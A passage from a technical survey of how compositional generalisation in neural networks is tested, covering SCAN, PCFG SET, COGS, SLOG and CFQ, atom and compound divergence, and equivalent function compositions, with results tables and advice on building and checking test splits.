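Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) argued in *Rearranging the Familiar* that the "jump" split mostly tests how fast a network can learn a new word. A network represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and it can treat "jump" like "run" only if their embeddings are similar. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the nearest command to "jump" scored only 0.15 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while "run" and "look" scored 0.73. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) made the related point in *Jump to better conclusions* that nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is a verb.

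Lake and Baroni had anticipated this and added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the others rose to 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32, which they considered too gradual for a system that applies rules. But their training recipe partly explains the size of the failure. Bastings and colleagues used a network with attention, a mechanism that lets it look back at particular input words as it writes each action, and stopped training when accuracy peaked on held-back training examples. Their network scored 12.5% with no extra commands, 58.2% with one and 99.6% with 32.

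To remove the problem of the new word, Loula and colleagues withheld combinations of words that the network knew well. They used the network design that had done best overall for Lake and Baroni.

| Withheld from training | Related training commands | Test command | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | "walk opposite right" | 47.6% |
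| Any verb directly followed by "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | "walk right" | 23.5% |
| Any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | "walk around right" | 2.5% |

The network could put a new verb into the pattern "around right" with almost perfect accuracy after seeing the pattern with just one other verb, but it could not build the pattern from "around" and "right". These results are better evidence of a compositional failure than the "jump" split, because every word was familiar. "Opposite right" and "around right" are new in the same way, but "around" requires four repetitions of the turn and "opposite" only two. Loula and colleagues suggest that some of the gap between the two arises because the repetitions are hard to keep track of.

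Bastings and colleagues also objected that a network can pass SCAN tests too easily. The right action at each step depends little on the actions already written, so a network can convert commands phrase by phrase. They took a network with attention and removed the connections that feed its latest output back into it. Its accuracy on the "turn left" split rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. They then reversed the task, so the network had to write a command for a given sequence of actions. Four left turns, for example, can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the next word depends on which command the network has begun. On the reversed task, the same change lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 16.9%. A high SCAN score therefore doesn't show that a network could handle tasks like translation, where each word of the output depends on the words before it.

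### Five tests on one artificial language

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes and colleagues argued that no single task can cover everything people mean by compositionality, and designed five tests. They ran all five on PCFG SET, an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Repeat A B C" gives "A B C A B C", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters, "echo" repeats the last letter, and "append" joins two strings. Instructions can also nest, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives "H G F I J I J".

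They generated about 100,000 examples with roughly the same spread of lengths and nesting depths as English sentences, and trained three kinds of network. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and the convolutional network combines neighbouring items layer by layer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets each position use information directly from every other position. The figures are averages over three runs.

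| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, common synonym | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, rare synonym | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism rows show how often two outputs of the same network agree, whether or not they are right. The overgeneralisation row shows how often a network applied a rule to exceptions, measured at the peak during training. The other rows show accuracy.

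To test systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues kept four pairs of neighbouring functions out of training, including "swap repeat". The networks had been trained on "swap" and "repeat" in other combinations, and were then tested on inputs like "swap repeat A B C", which gives "C B C A B A". All three networks scored 20 to 29 points lower than on the ordinary test set, although that set also contains many new combinations of functions and letters. One explanation the researchers offer is that the networks learn common pairs of functions as single units, which works only for pairs that appear in the training data.

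In the productivity test, networks trained on inputs with up to eight functions were tested on inputs with nine or more. Long inputs offer more chances to make a mistake, so a low score alone is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore compared these networks with ones that had seen long inputs in training. On inputs with the same number of functions, the LSTM and the convolutional network did about equally badly with or without long training examples, which suggests that long inputs were hard for them in general. The transformer did worse without long training examples, so its lower score reflects trouble with extrapolation.

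Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning unchanged. The researchers gave four functions a second name, such as "repeat_syn" for "repeat", and checked whether the output stayed the same when they switched names. In the easier version, both names were equally common. In the harder one, the new name appeared only in inputs with a single function, which made up 0.1% of the training set, much like "jump" in SCAN. The transformer's outputs still agreed 90% of the time, but two outputs can agree just because both are right. When at least one was wrong, the transformer's outputs agreed only 34% of the time, and the other two networks' outputs agreed 14% of the time or less. The networks seem to have learned the two names largely separately.

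Localism concerns whether a network works out the meaning of the inner parts first. In "echo append C , prepend B , A", for example, "prepend B , A" gives "A B", appending this to C gives "C A B", and echoing that gives "C A B B". The researchers made each network take these steps one at a time, using its own answer from each step in the next, and compared the final answer with the one it gave for the whole input. The two answers often differed, mainly because an intermediate string had more than five letters, the most that any function had received directly in training. A network might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although both give "E E D C B A". The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero once a string had six letters, which suggests that it had not learned "reverse" as an operation that applies to any string.

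In the overgeneralisation test, the researchers put exceptions into the training data and measured how often the networks applied the rule anyway, as children do when they say "goed". For example, "reverse echo A B C" should give "C C B A", but the training data gave "A B C C". When exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer function in the pair, the transformer followed the rule on 88% of them at its peak. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised at all. A higher figure isn't always better, since a good learner should eventually pick up real exceptions.

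The transformer did best on everything except localism, where the convolutional network did best, as one might expect from its use of local operations. Hupkes and colleagues warn against judging the three designs by these figures, because they used standard settings without tuning them. They also show that one network can score 98% on one aspect of compositionality and 50% on another, so a claim that a model "is compositional" needs to specify the aspect.

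### Words in new places and structures in new places

SCAN and PCFG SET contain very little grammar. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) comes closer to English by having a network translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes "cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)", which means that x1 is a cat and that x1 smiles in event x2. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

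COGS has a training set of 24,155 examples, an ordinary test set, and a generalisation set with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination. None of these combinations occurs in training, whereas tests based on compound divergence may only make the tested combinations rarer in training. Kim and Linzen divide the 21 cases into lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has never appeared before, and structural generalisation, in which the structure is new.

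| Kind | In training | In the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| Lexical | "Shark", on its own | "A shark examined the child" |
| Lexical | "The crocodile blessed William" | "A muffin was blessed" |
| Structural | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
| Structural | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor" |
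| Structural | "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" | "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" |

The hedgehog case requires what Hadley called strong systematicity, because "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training set. The test also puts words like this inside embedded clauses, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog".

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM from scratch, each with about 10 million weights. They averaged 96% to 99% on the ordinary test set and 16% to 35% on the generalisation set, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across random seeds. Results varied widely between cases. Every run of the transformer scored close to 100% on turning active verbs into passive ones, while no network scored much above zero on any structural case. Giving the networks 100 training examples of each held-out word instead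 of one raised scores a lot, but could only affect the lexical cases. A transformer five times larger scored no higher than the original.

Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 18/21, or about 86%. That score could easily be mistaken for general success. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the lexical and structural scores separately.

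Researchers disagree about whether structural tests are fair. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) discuss a strict definition, under which a test is fair only if the training data shows every operation with every form of input it will meet in the test. By this standard the hedgehog test is fair, because other simple noun phrases have appeared as objects in training, but the test with "the cake on the table" as subject is unfair, because no phrase of that form has appeared as a subject. Moisio and colleagues reject the definition as too strict, since people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met. Their objection is a good one if the claim being tested is that a model generalises as people do. Lexical tests are enough for a narrower claim, such as that a booking system will cope with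 the names of new customers.

Whether a test is lexical or structural also depends on how the task represents meaning. Moisio and colleagues repeated an experiment that adds phrases like "a man painting a spaceship" to the COGS training set, as subjects and as objects. When the formulas treated "painting" like the preposition "on", a transformer's accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the table" rose from 0% to 83.8%. The structural test had become a lexical one, because the network now only had to put "on" where it had seen "painting". When the formulas gave the new phrases their own label, accuracy reached only 32.0%. They got above 90% by using a slightly different formula notation and more varied noun phrases in training, so the 0% scores from 2020 do not show a permanent limit of transformers.

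### SLOG and the differences between structures

COGS's three structural cases are too few to show which structures cause trouble. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS to 17 structural cases, again with 1,000 test sentences each. The new cases involve relative clauses ("the cat that froze"), questions, and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another ("the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held"). The 17 cases fall into four groups.

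| Group | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | Up to two levels, and four levels | Three levels, and five to twelve |
| Modified phrases in new roles | "Noah saw the cat that froze" | "The cat that froze smiled" |
| Questions and relative clauses about a new role | "Who saw the cat?", "What did Emma see?" | "Who did Noah give the cake to?" |
| New types of question | "Emma said that the cat saw a fish", "What did the cat see?" | "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" |

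In Li and colleagues' tests, a transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, and two pretrained models, T5-base and the original LLaMA, scored 40.6% and 40.1%. These are early models, and their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A fourth system, AM-Parser, scored 70.8%. It uses a neural network to choose a type for each word and then combines the words by hand-written rules. It had done almost perfectly on COGS, but scored 0% on questions like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the version Li and colleagues used could not represent the link between "what" and "saw" across the main verb. Built-in rules thus guarantee only the combinations they can express. A later system with different rules, from Wei's *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), reached 90.7% overall.

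In COGS, a network might fail on deeper sentences only because they are usually longer. The unusual choice of depths here separates the effect of length from the effect of nesting, because three levels lie between depths that the networks had seen. The transformer trained from scratch scored 98.7% on three nested prepositional phrases ("on the mat on the floor in the office") but 0% on three levels of centre embedding, a failure that length can't explain.

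Li and colleagues also divided the sentences with five or more levels by whether the right answer was longer than any answer in training. When it wasn't, LLaMA scored 46.0% on nested prepositional phrases, 40.2% on nested clauses of the "Emma said that" kind, and 0% on centre embedding. When it was, all three transformers scored 0% on every kind. Length and depth therefore both caused failures.

Even a single group can mix easy and hard sentences. These all put a phrase like "a cat on the mat" in a role where the training sentences never had one:

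| Test sentence | Trained from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat" | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish" | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% |
| "A cat on a mat ate a fish" | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

In the two hardest sentences, "the mat" separates words that belong together, such as "cat" and "ate". The transformers tended to connect a verb to the nearest noun, so they often read "A cat on the mat froze" as meaning that the mat froze. This is a shortcut, like the rule "name the first noun", and it works as long as phrases like "on the mat" come at the end of the sentence.

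Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, found an extreme example of such mixing. Wei's system scored 41.4% on questions that contain a modified noun phrase. It correctly answered all 414 questions of some types, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and got all 586 questions of the other types wrong, such as "What did the cat on a table see?". The score therefore reflected how many questions of each type the test happened to contain.

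### Matching the test to the claim

The right test depends on what someone wants to claim about a model. On each test, a model can also score low for at least one reason that has little to do with combining parts.

| Claim | Suitable test | Another possible cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model can use a word as soon as it has learned it | Show the word alone in training and in sentences in the test ("jump", "shark") | Nothing in training shows what kind of word it is |
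| It can combine well-known words in a new way | Withhold a pair or pattern ("swap repeat", "around right") | The answer needs many repeated steps |
| It can use a known kind of phrase in a new role | Withhold the phrase from that role ("The cake on the table burned") | In training, such phrases went only with high position numbers |
| It can handle longer or deeper inputs | Train on short or shallow inputs and test on long or deep ones | It stops too early, or the answer needs symbols it has never produced |
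| It treats synonyms alike | Swap a word for its synonym and compare the outputs | It never properly learned one of the words |
| It works out inner parts first | Compare its answer to the whole with its answer in steps | The intermediate results are longer than any training input |
| It prefers rules to memorised cases | Add a few exceptions to the training data | The exceptions are common enough to be worth memorising |

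Before running any of these tests, the tester should check that the model has learned the ordinary task. The simplest recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tried scored below 1.5% on the random split and did as badly on the training commands, so failure on harder splits would have shown nothing about the networks' ability to combine familiar parts.

Several of the researchers examined early stopping. A network that writes its answer one symbol at a time has to produce an end marker when it is done, and one trained on short answers may learn to produce it too soon. Lake and Baroni tested for this on the length split by ignoring the end marker until the output had reached the right length. This raised accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2% for the network that did best on that split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the network that did best overall, so early stopping was a large part of the problem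 only for the first. Even with this help, the first network's accuracy fell from 95.8% on sequences of 24 actions to 22.8% on sequences of 48.

An easier check is to count how many wrong answers are an unbroken piece of the right one. In the productivity test of Hupkes and colleagues, these made up 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's, so early stopping was not the main cause. Kim and Linzen report that 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting in COGS ended too early. This is a different measure, because an answer that ends too early may also contain mistakes before that point. The figure therefore does not show that the networks would have been right if they had continued.

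The deeper sentences in COGS are also longer, so their formulas need position numbers that never appeared in training. Kim and Linzen doubt that this was the main obstacle, since only 0.5% of the depth errors had everything right except the numbers. Moisio and colleagues consider the two depth cases practically impossible for such networks because of the missing numbers. Both could be right, since the networks of 2020 made other errors, but a network without those faults might still have failed because of the missing numbers. The depth scores on COGS are therefore poor evidence that a network lacks productivity.

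Subjects like "the cake on the table" have a milder version of the problem. In COGS, such phrases always come after the verb, so the networks are trained on them only with higher position numbers. Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" to the SLOG training set. The subject cases remained very hard, so position numbers were not the whole explanation.

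Scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong. COGS normally uses exact-match accuracy, even though "A AND B" means the same as "B AND A" and variable names are arbitrary. Li and colleagues put the parts of each formula in alphabetical order and renumbered the variables before comparing formulas. A test whose answers have several equivalent forms needs a similar step.

Finally, the tester has to decide how deeply nested the test sentences need to be for the claim being tested. People rarely nest phrases more than five deep, or embed clauses in the middle of others more than two deep, but SLOG goes up to twelve. Li and colleagues defend this because such sentences are still grammatical and they want to test knowledge of the rules separately from the limits of human memory. If the claim is only that a model understands what people understand, failing at depth twelve does not count against that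 claim. Kim and Linzen scored depths three to five separately because people can follow clauses nested that deeply, and there too none of their networks got more than 3% right.

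## Building the split and measuring how new it is

After choosing what kind of combination to withhold, a tester has to divide the data and check how new the resulting test is. The test may differ from the training data in unintended ways, such as having rarer words, and combinations that look new may be trivial variants of familiar ones. Researchers have two main ways to check. They can compare how often each combination occurs in training and in the test, or they can examine whether the withheld combinations do anything that the training combinations don't.

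### Atom and compound divergence

The first method comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). They built a dataset called CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which has 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. The task is to translate each question into a query, written in the database language SPARQL, that would find the answer in Freebase, a large public database of facts. A program generated the questions and queries from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used each time. The rules are the atoms, and a connected group of rule applications is a compound.

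In a simplified version, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every name, verb and question pattern is equally common in both sets, but the verbs are swapped between the questions. Keysers and colleagues want a split to have both matching frequencies and new combinations, so that unfamiliar atoms can't explain a low score.

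They measure both with the same formula:

divergence = 1 − Σ pᵃ q¹⁻ᵃ

Here p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result is 0 if every item has the same share of both sets and 1 if the sets have no items in common. For atoms, a is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, a is 0.1, which gives much less weight to how common a compound is in training and much more to whether it occurs there at all.

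Suppose two compounds each make up 50% of the test set, while in training the first makes up 90% and the second 10%. With a = 0.1, the first contributes 0.9^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.530, and the second contributes 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.426. They add up to 0.956, so the divergence is about 0.04. If training contains only the first compound, the second contributes nothing and the divergence rises to about 0.46.

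| Shares of the two compounds in training | Divergence, a = 0.5 | Divergence, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 5% and 5%, with other compounds making up the rest | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Real compounds overlap, because a small group of rules often occurs inside the same larger group. To avoid double counting, Keysers and colleagues give the smaller compound less weight. If it occurs inside the same larger compound 80% of the time, it gets a weight of 0.2.

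Their splitting program starts with two empty sets and adds one question at a time to training or test, choosing the question that keeps atom and compound divergence closest to their targets. It sometimes removes questions to avoid getting stuck. For a maximum-divergence split, it makes compound divergence as high as it can while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. It makes some choices at random, so running it again gives a different split with about the same divergence.

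Keysers and colleagues used the same formula to measure older kinds of split, on CFQ and on the SCAN commands:

| Split | CFQ atoms | CFQ compounds | SCAN atoms | SCAN compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Long outputs held out | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Long inputs held out | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| Output patterns held out | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
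| Input patterns held out | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| Maximum divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

On CFQ, holding out output patterns barely changes which groups of rules occur together, and the compound divergence is close to that of a random split, even though no test query has the same form as a training query.

### How well divergence predicts accuracy

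Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 CFQ questions. The networks scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split and between 14.9% and 18.9% on the maximum-divergence splits. On SCAN, their scores fell from at least 99.9% on a random split to at most 6.1% on the maximum-divergence splits. The researchers tuned the networks' settings on a random split, because tuning them on data like the test would favour settings that suit one kind of novelty.

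They also built splits at steps of 0.1 in compound divergence, at least three per step, and found that accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²). The maximum-divergence test sets also have longer questions and queries than the training sets, but the ratio of training length to test length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation. More data did not remove the effect. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, trained transformers on up to about 900,000 examples, and the error rate at a divergence of 0.2 was still roughly ten times that of a random split.

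Divergence is less reliable for a single split. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ have almost the same compound divergence, yet the networks scored 29% to 37% on the first, about twice their average over all three. A tester who built only one of these splits could easily have ended up with a misleading score.

The low scores also came from networks trained from scratch. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, averaged 95% on the same splits by prompting a pretrained language model. The model broke each question into simpler ones. A program then picked worked examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions to cover as many of the question's parts as possible, and the model translated the simpler questions in turn before the full one. The researchers designed much of this procedure around the structure of the task, so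 the result reflects the whole system, not just the language model. The divergence of a CFQ split also doesn't account for the model's pretraining text.

### Divergence in data that people wrote

Questions written by people don't come with a record of the rules behind them. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) therefore take atoms and compounds only from the target query, which has a known syntax. In the query for a question about the longest river, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. They start from a random split and swap examples until every atom occurs at least once in training, then keep swapping to raise the compound divergence.

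They applied this to GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and to Spider, whose answers are written in the database language SQL. They fine-tuned T5 on each split. A template split puts different query forms in the training and test sets, much like the output-pattern split above.

| Dataset and split | T5 accuracy | Compound divergence | Test items with an atom missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
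| GeoQuery, random | 91.1% | 0.03 | 1.4% |
| GeoQuery, template | 87.0% | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| GeoQuery, maximum divergence | 54.3% | 0.19 | 0% |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1% | 0.17 | 4.3% |
| Spider, random | 82.0% | 0.03 | 6.2% |
| Spider, maximum divergence | 60.9% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Spider, template | 59.2% | 0.08 | 30.3% |
| Spider, length | 49.0% | 0.08 | 27.4% |

Higher divergence didn't always make a split harder here. On Spider, the maximum-divergence split has more than twice the divergence of the template split, but T5 did slightly better on it. Unseen atoms partly explain this. In the template split, T5 scored about 54% on items with an atom missing from training and about 62% on the rest, so some of its errors weren't failures to combine familiar parts. Requiring each atom to appear at least once in training may also be too weak. On the maximum-divergence split of GeoQuery, 53% of T5's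 errors were on items with an atom that appeared in only one training example.

The same divergence can also mean different things in different datasets. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) measured divergence in Europarl, which contains translated speeches from the European Parliament. The compounds were pairs of words with the grammatical relation between them, such as "our" as the possessor of "vigilance". Even random splits had compound divergences of 0.52 to 0.60, because so many word pairs in ordinary text are rare. A divergence of 0.5 would be extreme for GeoQuery but is unremarkable for Europarl, so testers should also report the divergence of a random split of the same size.

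They also built splits with a compound divergence of 1.0. To keep the calculation manageable, they had left out the 200 most common words and any that occurred fewer than ten times, so the test sentences still contained many familiar pairs. A standard translation-quality score was 4% to 8% lower on these splits than on splits with a divergence of 0.10, depending on the target language. This is far less than the drop on CFQ, but unlike CFQ's scoring, the translation score gives partial credit.

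### When higher divergence makes a test easier

Three years later, Moisio and colleagues found cases in which accuracy rose with divergence. They kept a SCAN-like test set fixed and put more and more invented verbs and sentence patterns into the training data, without making it much larger. Both divergences increased, and their transformers' accuracy rose from at most 3% to between 60% and 90%. Compound divergence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.96, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found a strong negative correlation.

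The last row of the table of toy divergences shows how this can happen. Both test compounds occur equally often in training, but other material makes up 90% of the training set. This raises the divergence to 0.21, about the same as when one of the two compounds is almost absent from training. The formula therefore gives similar values whether the training set lacks material that is in the test or just contains a lot of other material.

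Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is. They are right about comparisons between different training sets. The objection is weaker when a tester draws all the splits from one dataset and changes only how compounds are distributed between training and test, as Keysers and colleagues did. In either case, it helps to report the share of test compounds that never occur in training, a simpler figure, alongside the divergence.

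Another option is to measure novelty item by item. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained models on many compositional splits of five datasets. The models were either all right or all wrong on 75% to 87% of the test items, compared with 16% to 57% expected by chance. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the item and the training data.

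Their explanation is that an item is hard if its query contains a small structure, two to four connected symbols, that is unlike any in training. To score an item, they find the closest training match for each of its structures and use the weakest match. Two structures can match partially if they differ in one symbol and those two symbols tend to have the same neighbours. For example, if "exists" and "most" occur under the same symbols but share only half of the symbols that occur beneath them, their similarity is 0.75.

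Given one item that the models solved and one that they failed, this score ranks the solved item as easier 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. Item length did no better than guessing. Bogin and colleagues also report that their score, extended to whole splits, predicted difficulty better than compound divergence did. It also lets a tester see what is new in a split by looking at the worst-matched structures.

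### Combinations that only look new

All these measures compare the form of the combinations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026) that a test combination is new only if it computes a new function, mapping inputs to outputs in a way that no training combination does.

In each task, a model must apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "mode" returns the most common letter (the alphabetically first if there is a tie), and "filter" keeps only the vowels.

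| Sequence | Result for "banana" | Result for "kitten" |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then mode | a | t |
| Mode, then sort | a | t |
| Filter, then mode | a | e |
| Mode, then filter | a | nothing |

Sorting a string doesn't change which letter is most common, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort" give the same result for every string. If a model trains on the first and is tested on the second, the test sequence is new, but the model can answer correctly by applying the function it learned in training. Swapping "filter" and "mode" does create a new function, although the two orders still give the same result on strings like "banana".

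Pruthi and colleagues call two different sequences composition equivalent if they produce the same output for every input under consideration. SCAN also contains such cases, since "turn opposite left" and "turn left twice" both mean two left turns. The shared-equivalence fraction of a split is the proportion of test sequences that are equivalent to at least one training sequence. These test sequences don't penalize a model that really combines functions, since it will get them right too, but they can't distinguish it from a model that doesn't.

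CFQ seems to largely avoid this problem. In its maximum-divergence splits, only 2% to 8% of the query patterns in the test set also occur in the training set, compared with 73% in a random split.

### Direct models and shared equivalences

To test how much equivalence matters, Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers. A direct model outputs only the final string, and a step-by-step model also outputs the string after each function. They trained the models on a random 80% of the sequences, which contained two to six functions each.

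In one version of the task, the functions were six lookup tables, each replacing every letter with another chosen at random. Different orders of such tables almost never produce the same function, and a check on 1,000 strings found no two equivalent sequences. In the other version, the functions were six string operations, including "sort", "mode" and "filter", and many sequences of these were equivalent. The models scored 90% to 100% when applying their training sequences to new strings.

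With lookup tables, the direct models scored 0% on the withheld sequences at every length, even with only two functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. With string operations, the direct models got many withheld sequences right, especially those with four to six functions.

Padding raised the direct models' score on lookup tables from 0% to nearly 100%. Researchers often pad short sequences so that all inputs have the same length, and Pruthi and colleagues did this with an "identity" function that returns its input unchanged. With padding, the same two tables in the same order can appear in many versions that differ only in where the identity functions stand. A random split puts some of these versions in training and others in the test, so the higher score doesn't show that the models can handle new combinations.

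Pruthi and colleagues then varied the shared-equivalence fraction directly, using sequences of six string operations:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

When half of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, the models got only a tenth of the answers right, so having an equivalent was often not enough. Some groups of equivalent sequences had just four to six members, which left few for training. In the padded lookup-table task, the direct models needed four or five members of a group in training before they could handle the rest. Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model from Google, depended on shared equivalences in the same way after fine-tuning.

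### How similar is equivalent?

Few pairs of string operations agree on every input, so grouping them requires a threshold for agreement. Pruthi and colleagues ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked the two if their outputs matched on more than 1% of those inputs. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed one group. The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds.

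| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no groups shared | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Other runs at the 1% threshold gave 0.4% and 78%, so small differences in this table mean little, but large ones matter. At a threshold of 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs count as different, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. A tester would then describe the split as free of equivalences and credit the model with 84%.

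The 1% threshold links sequences through chains, so two members of a group may agree on almost nothing, and the 720 possible sequences of six operations form only 14 groups. These groups also tend to differ in which operations come last. Dividing them between training and test may therefore leave certain operations missing from training in the positions where the test uses them, which would lower accuracy even if models didn't depend on equivalences. The lookup-table experiments used random splits, which avoid this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that direct models depend on equivalences.

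A simple baseline would make any threshold easier to interpret. For each test sequence, the tester finds the training sequence that gives the same output on the largest share of inputs, and records that share. The average of these shares is roughly what a model could score by substituting the nearest familiar function. If the baseline is 80% and a model scores 84%, only about 4 points are left to explain by combination.

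### Module coverage

Step-by-step models had trouble with a different property of the split. Module coverage describes how fully the training set shows each function in the positions, and next to the neighbours, that the test uses. Pruthi and colleagues measure a gap in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions:

gap = Σ q ln(q/p)

For positions, q is the share of test sequences with a given function in a given position, and p is the same share in training. The measure sums over functions and averages over positions. For neighbours, it does the same with pairs of adjacent functions.

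If two functions each come first in half of the test sequences, but in 90% and 10% of the training sequences, the gap for that position is about 0.51. If one of them never comes first in training, the gap is infinite. Unlike compound divergence, which can't exceed 1, this measure has no upper limit, so it is best to list missing positions and pairs separately before calculating it.

The step-by-step models were almost always right when training and test sequences had the same number of functions. When the numbers differed, they did well only if the test number was close to the training number. Padding again partly explains this. Every sequence had seven positions, with identity functions filling the unused ones, so a model trained on six functions saw one identity function per sequence, while a test with three functions had four. The test therefore put functions in unfamiliar positions even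 though the sequence length stayed the same.

Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this by changing coverage while keeping the number of functions fixed. At each position, they made half of the functions more common in training and the other half more common in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the gap widened, for both direct and step-by-step models. Strong bias also reduced the number of different training sequences from 360 to 50, so they ran a control with equally few sequences and no bias. With string operations, the coverage effect shrank but remained. With lookup tables, coverage accounted for nearly the whole drop, and unfamiliar neighbours lowered accuracy less unless the pair never appeared in training.

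Equivalences affected the step-by-step models too. With string operations, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. This never happened with lookup tables, where an intermediate error almost always makes the final answer wrong. If a test contains equivalences, the tester should score the intermediate results as well as the final answer.

### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

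Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in real code. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, includes a task in which a model reads a program and predicts its output. It often has several solutions to the same problem that compute the same function in different ways. The researchers picked nine problems with six solutions each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. In separate runs, they added four of the six solutions to the training data for none of the problems, five of them, or all nine.

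Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially for problems whose other solutions were in the training data, and only slightly for the rest. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognising names. One of the nine, "minLength", improved even without its equivalents in the training data, perhaps because similar programs appeared there under other names.

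This experiment is weaker than the ones with strings. Solutions to one problem also share their input format and typical answers, and either could help a model. The researchers could not control coverage, length or structure here, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. Their main results concern functions applied one after another, and they leave open whether the same holds for nested or branching combinations. They repeated some of the tests with a 12-layer transformer and saw similar trends, but that model is still tiny compared with those of 2026.

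### Checks for a new split, in order

Removing items at one step changes the measurements at the next, so divergence is measured after the checks that alter the test set.

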